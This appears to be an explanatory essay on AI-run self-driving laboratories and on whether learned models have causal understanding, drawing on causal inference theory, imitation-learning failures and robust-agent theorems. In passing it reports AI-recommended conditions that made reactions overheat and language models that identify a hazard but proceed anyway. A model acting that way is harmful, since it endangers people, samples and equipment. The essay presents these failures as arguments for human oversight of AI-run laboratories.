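# Causal understanding and statistical pattern matching in AI that controls physical experiments

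## What happens when an AI system runs a physical experiment?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Researchers use them to look for new materials, tune catalysts, improve chemical syntheses and engineer proteins. The idea is older than the current wave of AI. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), which compares two ways of choosing experiments on a small colour-mixing task, cites a 1978 doctoral thesis on computer-assisted optimisation in analytical chemistry and a "robot scientist" that King and colleagues described in 2004.

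The software that makes the choices has changed. Much of it now consists of learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A growing share consists of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A wrong command to a physical laboratory can do more harm than a false sentence from a chatbot. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that such a command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

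Automated laboratories differ in how much they leave to software. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) places them on a spectrum: robotic laboratories repeat predefined operations, self-driving ones use observations to choose later experiments, "dark" ones are meant to keep running and handle their own faults, and agentic ones turn a scientific goal into plans and instrument calls. A single laboratory can do several of these at once.

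### One turn of the cycle

In each cycle, the software chooses settings, something translates them into instrument commands, machines execute the commands, a sensor measures the outcome, and software interprets the measurement before the next choice. The standard description has three steps (select an experiment, execute it, update the model), but the finer division is more useful here because errors enter at different points.

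In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, a language model chose the experiments. Che, Thavarajah and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make protein more cheaply in a cell-free mixture, as they describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 wrote experimental designs as digital files. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, a program then checked whether each design was scientifically sound and whether the machines could physically run it, and only designs that passed went to the robots in Boston. The results went back to the model. Over repeated rounds, the cost per gram of protein fell by 40%, and the yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre.

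An instruction such as "Transfer 10 microlitres from vessel A to vessel B" has to be translated into a series of motions, a step that is easy to overlook. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on laboratory safety from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Peking University and several other Chinese institutions, breaks a single visit to a vessel into six motions. The pipette tip moves forward along the x, y and z axes to enter the liquid, then back along z, y and x. The order matters because a tip that moves sideways before it lifts can hit the vessel. The English instruction leaves out the motions and their order, as well as the speed profile, acceleration limit and position bounds that each motion needs.

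The machines that execute the commands are often ordinary commercial products. The laboratory in *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* integrates six devices around a custom workbench, including a liquid-handling station that pipettes, heats and shakes, a robot arm that carries plates, and a plate reader that measures how samples absorb or emit light. Mundane problems can also interrupt execution. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the products with X-rays around the clock. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work halts and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed and looks through the cameras.

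Measurement then reduces the experiment to a few numbers. AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai, tests for African swine fever virus by dissolving a freeze-dried reagent in 42 microlitres of buffer and adding 5 microlitres of sample and 3 of activator. It takes one fluorescence reading at the start and one after each of five 5-minute incubations at 39 °C, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), so the software receives six readings.

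Those readings still need interpreting, and the system can get the interpretation wrong. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that made the intended product along with an unexpected ring-shaped by-product. The two had the same mass-to-charge ratio, so standard mass spectrometry did not separate them. The system treated the step as a success, went on to the next reactions and ended with a complex mixture. A related problem arose at the A-Lab, whose 2023 paper in *Nature* reported dozens of new materials. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected. A misreading is worse in a closed loop than in a notebook, because the system builds the next experiment on it before anyone has looked.

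### Three kinds of learned component

"The AI" in such a laboratory can mean a surrogate model, a trained controller or a language-model agent. These systems learn from different data, and a criticism of one may not apply to another.

A surrogate model predicts an experiment's result from its settings. *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* describes the usual arrangement as a surrogate function combined with a sampling method that keeps the number of experiments low. Suppose the laboratory has run *n* experiments with settings *x*₁ … *xₙ* (temperatures, say, or concentrations) and has measured results *y*₁ … *yₙ*. The surrogate fits these pairs and returns, for any untried setting *x*, a predicted result μ(*x*). In Bayesian optimisation, the most common method, it also returns a measure of its own uncertainty, σ(*x*). One standard rule picks the *x* with the largest value of

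μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*),

where κ is a number that sets how strongly the search favours unexplored regions. The laboratory runs that experiment, adds the new pair to the data and refits.

The data are few, local and narrow, but they come from settings that the laboratory chose deliberately, which matters for distinguishing causation from prediction. *A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* describes the goal as learning how controllable inputs influence an output property such as yield or stability. A surrogate model of yield contains no information about whether the flask will break, unless someone also measures that or adds a limit by hand.

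A trained controller works on a much shorter timescale. It reads sensors and adjusts a heater, valve or magnet, often many times a second, to keep some quantity at its target. It learns from recordings of the equipment in use or by trial and error, usually in a simulator because mistakes would damage real hardware. Some processes require some form of automatic control. Flash Joule heating, which makes materials with a burst of current, heats a sample past 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, far too fast for a person to intervene.

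Many fast controllers are not learned, and language models have begun to write them. Anthropic describes tests in which its model Claude nudged a laser, checked through a camera where the beam had gone, and repeated this until it could write a fixed script that aligned the laser in one command. The quantum-computing company QuEra had an agent develop a controller that restores a laser's precise frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. The language model is not involved while the alignment script runs, so anything it got wrong is already in the code.

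A language-model agent is a large language model that plans steps and issues commands to tools or instruments. Its training data are the broadest of the three and the furthest removed from laboratory work, consisting of text and images mostly produced by people for other people. At run time it also receives manuals, instrument readings and earlier results. Anthropic acknowledges that learning about the physical world in this way leaves Claude with limits in spatial and physical reasoning that still require expert oversight. In its example, from the biotechnology company Genentech, protein samples foamed and caused errors, and researchers had to guide Claude to see that these were physical failures that no software change would fix. It is unclear from this single anecdote whether Claude lacked knowledge of foam or just didn't suspect it.

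### How far a step is reversible

Most laboratory mistakes have minor consequences. Whether to trust a learned model with a step therefore depends on what happens if the step is wrong and whether anyone can correct it afterwards.

| Result of the step | Example | What it takes to recover |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor reading | Querying a thermometer | Nothing, in most cases |
| Reagent used up | Dispensing buffer into a plate | Money and restocking |
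| Unique sample destroyed | Spending the last of a patient's biopsy | Nothing brings it back |
| Equipment damaged | Driving a robot arm into an instrument | Repair or replacement, and lost time |
| Person harmed | Releasing a toxic gas | Perhaps no recovery at all |

From here on, an irreversible action means a physical step whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable expense and effort. The table does not rank strictly by reversibility. If it did, the pump and biopsy rows would change places, because a laboratory can replace a pump but not a biopsy. Damaged equipment is lower in the table because the forces that break machines are often the ones that hurt people. Reading can also affect a sample. For example, the light of a fluorescence microscope gradually bleaches the dyes it illuminates.

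The same command can belong in different rows. "Dispense 5 microlitres" uses up reagent when the tube holds stock solution and may destroy something irreplaceable when it holds a clinical specimen, and nothing in the command shows which. The incidents that *Safe-SDL* lists from existing laboratories are also hard to place without more detail. They include reactions that overheated under AI-recommended conditions, robot collisions caused by incomplete spatial models or blocked sensors, misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures, and protocol deviations that compromised biological containment. The list gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), which predates the current agents, called for safeguards against accidents ranging "from near-misses to catastrophic failures".

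### Laboratories in late 2026

Until recently, connecting a language model to laboratory equipment took weeks or months of custom engineering because each manufacturer's devices have their own interface. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification meant to cut that work to hours or minutes. Its core is a driver, software that sits between a computer and a device and lets the computer operate the device through simple "read" commands (get the temperature) and "write" commands (set the temperature). Users add notes in ordinary language about things the code does not show, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses these notes to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits will be enforced.

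*Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the standard works with any company's language model, but not with equipment that lacks a programming interface. The early uses are modest. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had an agent run dose-response experiments across three computers with incompatible interfaces, about three times faster than before. A doctoral student at the University of Washington used an agent to watch a DNA-copying reaction and stop it at the right moment. On the scale above, "read" is nearly always harmless, and "write" covers all the other rows.

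AutoDNA's AI agents design the experiment as well as run it. Wu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described the system in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular operations* (*Nature*, 4 November 2026). A user types a request, and a planner agent divides the job among other agents that search the literature, manage reagents, design the protocol, write instrument code and control the hardware. 江 (2026) explains in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* that the system presents each instrument to the agents as a set of "atomic services" with a plain-language description and a uniform code interface. A pipette has two of these services, transfer and mix. The generated code runs in simulation before it runs on the machines.

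In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in 78 strands of DNA and read the data back without error. The run took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, or nearly one a minute. In another demonstration, the system tuned an enzymatic method of making DNA until the average yield per step reached 97.8%, level with published results from human experts. People cleared away waste and restocked supplies during the storage run. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that, across the whole project, humans also built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. In these demonstrations AutoDNA worked only with nucleic acids and did not manipulate cells or animals, so most of its operations probably risked little more than reagents and time. The clearest exception came when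 AutoDNA identified a cancer mutation in a clinical sample.

Both projects start from equipment that people have chosen and installed. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to automate that step too. They observe that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for. Their system takes a scientific goal and works out the laboratory's layout, the robots' skills and the workflow. It also produces a digital twin, a software copy of the laboratory for trying out commands. They tested the system on a real synthesis of quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. The procedures in such a laboratory may be new, so they have a shorter record of safe use.

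### The charge against language models

*Safe-SDL* (February 2026) proposes a safety architecture for laboratories like these. Its argument begins in the introduction with the claim that language models "operate through statistical pattern recognition rather than causal understanding of physical processes".

The argument is that ordinary laboratory safety assumes a trained person is present at critical moments. A chemist recognises the early signs that a reaction is about to run away and cools it, and a biologist spots contamination and changes the protocol. When software makes the decisions, this tacit knowledge is lost unless someone builds it into the system. On this view, language models do not supply it because they have no inherent awareness of physical constraints or material properties, so they can write a protocol that is correct in form but dangerous to carry out.

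*Safe-SDL* calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" and gives the example of an AI planner that issues a command to inject a whole dose of catalyst at once so that the reaction finishes quickly. A simulation predicts that this would raise the temperature to 300 °C, beyond what the reactor's cooling can handle. Adding the same catalyst drop by drop over thirty minutes keeps the temperature within bounds. A syntax check would pass either version because both are well formed.

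However, the paper defines the gap in two ways that are not equivalent. The first is the distance between a valid command and a safe one, which a laboratory can measure by counting outputs. The second is the distance between "linguistic competence and physical understanding", which concerns what happens inside the model. Evidence for the first does not establish the second. A chemist who understands heat release can still order a dangerous addition after misreading a label, and a program that understands nothing can stay safe by following a good list of prohibitions.

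*Safe-SDL* mainly provides evidence about models' outputs. It relies on LabSafety Bench, which tests whether language models can identify hazards and choose suitable responses in written laboratory scenarios, and it reports that models frequently miss hazards. This is a good reason not to let those models work unsupervised, but it is weaker evidence about causal understanding, since a model can fail a question because it lacks a fact about a particular chemical. The tested models also predate February 2026, and later models may do better or worse.

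The claim is also specifically about language models. Surrogate models and trained controllers don't process language, so it doesn't directly apply to them, though a critic could fairly say that both fit patterns in data and ask what happens when conditions change.

Much of the paper's practical advice would hold even if the claim were wrong, since chemists have causal understanding and still work behind blast shields. But the claim does affect how far to trust a model's judgement in conditions nobody has tried before, where much research takes place. A model's record on familiar procedures is a poor guide there if it only matches patterns, but may count for more if it has some grasp of what causes what. The introduction to *Safe-SDL* does not define "causal understanding", so a test of the claim must first specify what a model would need in order to have it.

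## How does predicting an outcome differ from knowing what an action will cause?

Causal knowledge is knowledge of what would happen if someone changed something, while prediction requires only knowledge of what tends to occur together. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with dice. Someone rolls two dice out of sight and reports only their sum and their difference. The reported sum helps predict the difference but has no effect on it. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if the person reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 one time in six, as it is for any roll of two dice, because changing the reported sum doesn't change the dice.

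The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that distinguishes the two. P(*Y* | *X* = *x*) is the probability of an outcome *Y* among the cases where *X* happened to take the value *x*. P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)), which uses what is called the do-operator, is the probability of *Y* if someone sets *X* to *x* in every case. For the dice, the first probability is 1 and the second is 1/6.

A structural causal model gives both expressions an exact meaning. It has background variables *U*, which stand for everything outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. It also has the variables of interest and, for each of these, a function that computes it from its causes. A model of a reaction that might overheat could have three lines:

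- *Z* ← *f*₁(*U*₁), how vigorous the reaction is
- *X* ← *f*₂(*Z*, *U*₂), whether the chemists cool it beforehand
- *Y* ← *f*₃(*X*, *Z*, *U*₃), whether it overheats

To compute the effect of cooling every batch, we replace the line for *X* with *X* ← 1 and recompute *Y*. We leave the other two lines unchanged, which assumes that cooling acts on the flask in the same way whether a chemist or a program ordered it. In this model *Z* is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome, so P(*Y* | *X* = *x*) and P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) generally differ.

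### A log in which cooling looks harmful

Suppose a laboratory has a log of 200 batches (an invented number). Its chemists can usually tell from the recipe which reactions will be vigorous, and they pre-cool mostly those.

| Type of batch | Cooled | Not cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Vigorous | 20 of 80 overheated (25%) | 4 of 5 overheated (80%) |
| Mild | 0 of 20 overheated (0%) | 1 of 95 overheated (about 1%) |
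| All | 20 of 100 overheated (20%) | 5 of 100 overheated (5%) |

Cooling goes with less overheating among both the vigorous and the mild batches. In the bottom row, which combines the two groups, cooled batches overheated four times as often as uncooled ones, because 80% of the cooled batches were vigorous, compared with 5% of the uncooled ones. Anyone who read only that row would wrongly conclude that cooling quadruples the risk. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

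The adjustment formula corrects for this. It takes the overheating rate within each type of batch and averages these rates, weighting each type by its share of all batches:

P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *Z* = *z*) × P(*Z* = *z*), summed over the values *z*.

The raw percentages are averages of the same rates with different weights, namely the share of each type among the cooled batches or among the uncooled ones. Of the 200 batches, 85 were vigorous (42.5%) and 115 mild (57.5%), which gives:

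- all cooled: 0.25 × 0.425 + 0 × 0.575 ≈ 10.6%
- none cooled: 0.80 × 0.425 + 0.0105 × 0.575 ≈ 34.6%

So cooling cuts the risk by more than two thirds. Under the chemists' practice, 25 of 200 batches overheated, or 12.5%. A program that used the bottom row to decide what to do would stop cooling and raise the rate to about 34.6%. A program that used the adjusted figures could cool only the vigorous batches and lower the rate to about 11.2%, nearly as good as cooling every batch.

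The formula holds only if *Z* covers every factor that influences both the choice and the outcome, and includes nothing that the action itself changes. Adjusting for the flask's temperature ten minutes into the reaction, for example, would hide part of what cooling does. The data must also contain both choices for every type of batch, a condition called overlap. That condition is only just met here, since the 80% rests on five batches. A standard 95% confidence interval for four in five is about 28% to over 99%, and that uncertainty alone could put the "none cooled" figure anywhere between 13% and 43%. If the chemists had been more careful and cooled every vigorous batch, the log would contain no information about what happens without cooling in the cases that matter most.

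### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactual. His example of an association, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. A shop can learn this from its receipts, but it can't tell from them alone how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect sales.

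| Level | A question about the batches | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How often do cooled batches overheat? | The log |
| Intervention (doing) | How often would batches overheat if we cooled them all? | A randomised trial, or the log plus causal assumptions |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | This uncooled batch overheated. Would cooling have saved it? | A model of the mechanism, or at least some of its properties |

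The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues says that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, then with probability 1, knowing all its facts at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. This is because another model matches it on every lower-level fact but differs higher up. The theorem is usually stated with an "almost" because there are exceptions between intervention and counterfactuals. For instance, experiments do settle the counterfactuals in a fully deterministic model. There are no exceptions between association and intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also notes that, without assumptions, observations never settle all the effects of actions. This is because, for any model in which some variables depend on others, one can build a rival that generates the same data but in which a single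 hidden variable drives all of them and none of them affects another.

Without the information on vigour, only the bottom row of the cooling log is left. Of the 100 cooled batches, 20 overheated, and nobody knows how many of the 100 uncooled ones would have overheated if the chemists had cooled them. If the chemists had cooled all 200 batches, between 20 and 120 would have overheated, or 10% to 60%. The same reasoning gives 2.5% to 52.5% if they had cooled none. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the log even whether cooling helps, and a million more batches with the same proportions would not narrow the ranges.

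A lack of correlation also doesn't prove that an action has no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models in which treatment and recovery look like independent coin flips. The treatment does nothing in one model, but in the other, giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

Similarly, experiments may not show what would have happened to a particular batch under a different action. Even if the rates in the table are exactly right and vigour is the only confounder, the chance that cooling would have saved one of the four vigorous batches that overheated without it could be anywhere from about 69% to about 94%. The rates don't show whether the batches that overheat with cooling would also have overheated without it. Accident investigators ask such questions, but a program that only has to choose the next step can mostly do without the answers.

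Even a correct average effect can mislead. In an invented medical example from the same chapter, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. A program that withdrew the drug based on this average effect would also do harm, because the doctors were prescribing it mostly to the patients it helped. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with it.

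Bareinboim and colleagues take their theorem to mean that causal inference needs information besides the data, and they warn against concluding that it is impossible. Much of their chapter is about how little extra information is needed. A diagram of which variables influence which is often enough, even without the functions that relate them. In parts of the natural sciences, researchers need even less help from data because they already know the mechanism. A chemist who knows how much heat a reaction releases and how much its cooling jacket can remove may be able to calculate the effect of a faster addition without consulting a log.

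### When prediction is enough

A purely predictive model will do in any of these situations:

- Someone randomised the actions in the data.
- The data include every confounder, and the model uses them.
- The system only forecasts, and its forecasts change nothing.

Randomising means, for example, tossing a coin for each batch to decide whether to cool it. The toss doesn't depend on how vigorous the batch is, so the vigorous batches spread evenly over both groups apart from chance, and P(*Y* | *X* = *x*) equals P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)). The data behind surrogate models come fairly close to this, because software chose most of the settings from earlier results and not from a chemist's unrecorded hunch. But if an optimiser raises the temperature a little every day while a reagent slowly goes stale, the surrogate may still wrongly attribute the falling yield to the heat. Running the settings in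 random order would fix that.

It is harder to verify that every confounder has been recorded, because no test on the data shows that one is missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which deals with algorithms in courts, hospitals and welfare offices, gives the example of a judge swayed by a defendant's demeanour, which no database contains. In a laboratory, the unrecorded confounder might be the colour of a solution or an odd smell. Even if every confounder is recorded, the data must also meet the overlap requirement from the cooling example, and "cooled" must mean the same thing in the log as it will when the program does the cooling.

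Suppose a night-shift supervisor sees a flask in an ice bath and wants to forecast how likely it is to overheat. If the supervisor knows nothing else about the batch and the chemists keep choosing as before, the right answer is the raw figure of 20%, not the adjusted 10.6%.

A forecast can also guide some actions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* borrows the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella, who needs only a rain forecast because carrying the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and everybody already knows what it does if rain falls. The paper also cites a more general result by Liu and colleagues, that prediction is adequate for targeting an action if and only if some available action improves the outcome for everyone, whatever their circumstances. If pre-cooling never spoiled a batch, a laboratory short of ice could send it to the batches with the highest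 predicted risk. But many laboratory steps help in some cases and hurt in others, so the laboratory needs to know their effects.

According to *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), a system can choose well if it ranks its options correctly, even if it is wrong about the size of each effect. In the cooling example, estimated risks of 5% and 15% would lead to the same choice as 10.6% and 34.6%. The raw log fails even this weaker standard because its figures put the options in reverse order. A correct ranking also isn't enough when a laboratory must keep the risk below a stated limit.

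Problems tend to begin when people use a forecasting system to choose actions. Medicine has the most experience with this. *From algorithms to action* (2022), a comment on cancer care, points out that models that predict patients' outcomes assume a fixed treatment policy. They can pass every validation study and still cause harm once doctors use them to choose treatments, because that use changes the policy. Similarly, uncooled batches in the cooling log overheat 5% of the time, but the rate rises to 34.6% once someone acts on that figure.

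That failure would be visible, but *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a kind that is not. For example, a model might predict overheating from the type of reaction. Under the chemists' practice, its predictions are 28% for vigorous batches and 1% for mild ones, so the laboratory decides the vigorous ones are unlikely to succeed and stops using ice on them. Now 80% of them overheat. The model separates good batches from bad ones better than before, and someone who checked only that would call the deployment a success. Checking calibration, meaning whether the predicted percentages match the observed ones, would expose the jump from 28% to 80%. But calibration is a poor test of a decision tool. The same paper proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it has left the distribution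 of outcomes unchanged.

### Controllers that copy a symptom

In imitation learning, a controller learns from recordings of an expert to predict what the expert did from what the sensors showed at each moment. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, identified a way this goes wrong, which they illustrate with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that is given views of both the road and the dashboard can match the recordings closely by braking whenever the light is on. It drives badly, because the light comes on only after the car has braked. An identical network with the dashboard masked has to use the view of the road, and it drives well.

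A laboratory controller might learn when to open a coolant valve by imitating a technician, with the valve's current status among its inputs. Because the technician usually leaves an open valve open, that status is an excellent predictor of the technician's next action. The controller could therefore score very well on recordings but never open the valve when a reaction starts to run away.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs of several simulated control tasks and video games. With the same demonstrations and network design, the controllers with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted unseen expert moves better than the other controllers did but played worse. The paper also cites driving results by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game.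 A network that received the car's recent path fitted held-out recordings more closely than one that did not, but it had nearly twice as many collisions (an average of 6.49 against 3.38, with a large spread).

"More data makes it worse" can mean more input variables, as in those tests, or more examples. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a case where more examples made results worse. Simulated cars were trained on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving, and in most scenarios 10 hours gave the best results. One reason was what the paper calls the inertia problem: in the recordings a stopped car nearly always stays stopped for the next moment, so the network learned to connect low speed with not accelerating, and cars stopped and never set off again. The share of runs that failed in this way grew with the amount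 of data. The extra hours came from a single simulated town and had little variety, so the finding applies to adding similar data, and more varied data might have helped.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many such failures to programs that learn to repeat the expert's last action. If a car waits at a red light and then drives off, such a program will be wrong only when the light turns green, which is the only moment that requires a decision. A chemist who watches a stable reaction for three hours and then shuts it down in ten seconds would produce much the same kind of recording.

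Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that the problem is causal. They argue that de Haan and colleagues' experiments contain no true confounder, because the learner could observe every relevant variable. They attribute the failures to distribution shift driven by feedback, in which a small mistake changes what the controller sees next and leads to more mistakes, until the controller is in situations the expert never entered. They argue that plain imitation would succeed with a flexible enough network and unlimited data covering all situations. They concede that if a cause of the expert's actions is missing from the data, the controller can fail however much data it has.

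Spencer and colleagues seem to be right about the definition. Their account also suggests a different remedy. A gap in coverage calls for recordings of recoveries from mistakes or practice in a simulator, while a missing cause calls for a new sensor or an experiment. For a laboratory, their concession may matter more than their objection, because technicians act on things that no instrument logs.

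The problem persists in robotics. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and note that each known instance has needed its own fix. They study a small add-on network that learns to correct a large robot model from moments when a human operator takes over. The natural design feeds the large model's intended action into the add-on. They prove that this turns the task into imitating the operator from scratch, because the add-on can cancel the large model's action and replace it, and no amount of data removes that solution. The harm comes from asking a small network to learn a hard skill from a handful of takeovers; the proof doesn't show that the replacement must be bad. They therefore leave that input out. With this change and two hours of human corrections, a robot's success at plugging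 a connector into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, although that figure compares the whole method with the uncorrected robot and doesn't isolate the effect of removing the input.

### Are "causal" and "statistical" opposites?

*Safe-SDL* contrasts statistical pattern recognition with causal understanding, a distinction with a long history. Pearl has said that answering causal questions means "snapping out of statistical vocabulary". The statistician Andrew Gelman called it "baffling" that Pearl wraps statistical problems in causal structure, and he doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. But he strongly agrees with Pearl, in his review *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), about a division of labour in which causal models describe what influences what and statistics is used to estimate how much.

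Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* that the disagreement over whether statistics can answer causal questions is mostly about what "statistical" means. Statistics can't answer them if the word covers only correlations among the variables someone happened to observe, but it can if the word covers probability models in general. In their example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin and have longer headaches, so the average headache would last longer at higher doses even if aspirin did nothing. To find the effect of a dose, they write down a single probability model of two worlds. In the observed world severity influences the dose, and in the other world somebody assigns the dose regardless of severity. The worlds share the same physiology, so data from one inform predictions about the other. This gives the same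 answer as Pearl's method without using the do-operator. Lattimore and Rohde (2019) had reached a similar result in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*.

The hierarchy theorem still applies. Both papers require the modeller to state how the world with the intervention relates to the world in the data, which is a causal assumption in any notation. In the pre-cooling calculation, the assumption enters through the decision to weight by 42.5% and 57.5%, which is justified only if vigour is the sole confounder. Every number in the calculation is an ordinary frequency from the log, and a program with no representation of cause could do the arithmetic.

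A system fitted to data by statistical methods can therefore still have causal knowledge. Epidemiologists routinely fit causal models this way. But a good fit to data doesn't show that a system has such knowledge, as the Pong players demonstrate. The test is whether its answers stay right when someone sets a variable that was only observed in the data. Whether trained models pass this test is an empirical question.

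## Do learned models contain causal knowledge of the physical world?

Learned models can contain causal knowledge. A theorem shows that a model must contain it if the model performs well enough under enough different changes to its surroundings, but this condition is far stricter than anything the laboratory tests described below check. Experiments on particular models give mixed results. Some models predict very accurately without learning the mechanism behind the data. Many language models can describe what a dangerous step would do, but they miss hazards in a scene, misinterpret their own test results, or identify the danger but proceed anyway.

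### What success under many changes would prove

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned if its decisions stay good when its environment changes. The environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and a utility function scores the result. Each change is an intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value, shifts it by a constant, or applies one of several such changes at random. The agent is told which intervention has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret, δ, is the gap between its average score and the best achievable average.

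If regret is zero under every such change, one can use the agent's choices alone to recover the causal diagram of everything that influences the score, including all the probabilities in it. This holds for almost all environments; the exceptions need finely tuned numbers. If regret is small, one can recover an approximate diagram. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can work out good decisions for all these changes.

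The proof looks for the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a program must decide whether to cool a batch before it can tell whether the batch is vigorous (the numbers are invented). Ice costs 1 unit and always works, and an uncooled vigorous batch costs 10. Cooling therefore pays once the chance of a vigorous batch exceeds 10%. Now someone swaps in a vigorous batch with probability *q* and otherwise leaves things alone. If a share *p* of ordinary batches is vigorous, the chance becomes

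*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*,

and a program with no regret starts cooling when this reaches 0.1. If it switches at *q* = 0.0625, then *p* must be 0.04. Nobody had to ask the program how common vigorous batches are. Richens and Everitt repeat the trick for variables further upstream, one link at a time, until they have the whole diagram.

The changes also show whether a program relies on causes or symptoms. If someone adds a frothing agent to every flask, a program that treats foam as a sign of a vigorous reaction will use ice on flasks that don't need cooling.

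None of this shows that any existing model has causal knowledge. The theorem covers agents that do well under every such intervention on every relevant variable, including variables they cannot observe, and a good record in normal operation falls far short of that. Richens and Everitt expect that success under a smaller set of changes implies partial causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. They also warn that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't mean the agent can learn it. An agent trained only on the pooled cooling log, with no information on vigour, could not meet the theorem's condition however long it trained, because the log fits several causal models.

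The original theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that affect the score. This is true of making a forecast but not of adding a reagent, so the assumption excludes most of what a laboratory program does. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem without this assumption.

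A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, praises the result but objects to the phrase "world model". The theorem shows that an outsider who questions the agent in the right way can reconstruct a causal diagram from its behaviour. It does not establish whether the agent contains anything like that diagram and consults it. Similarly, economists can derive a utility function from a person's consistent bets without supposing that the person has one written down. The post also calls it unnatural that the agent is told of each change, since a real agent would have to detect it through sensors. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder than coping with an announced one, so the theorem also covers any agent that manages it.

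Both the reply and the point about structure seem right. Structure matters to a laboratory mainly in untested conditions, where two programs that made identical choices in every test may still choose differently.

### How much an agent must know to reach its goals

Most laboratory agents face new goals more often than new laws of nature. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, fully observes its current state, and receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one". The depth *n* of a goal is its number of steps, and the failure rate δ measures how far the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. When a competent agent must choose between two incompatible sub-goals, it tends to pick the one it is more likely to achieve,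 so its choices can be used to estimate how likely each outcome is.

Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. An outsider can extract an estimate from the agent's choices whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For goals 50 steps deep and a failure rate of 4%, the estimated probability of a transition that happens half the time is within about 10 percentage points of the true value. For an event with a 1% chance, the bound is about 2 points, twice the event's own probability. An agent can therefore meet the guarantee even if its choices imply that the event never happens. Most laboratory accidents are rare transitions, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with imperfect success or limited horizons need not learn such transitions.

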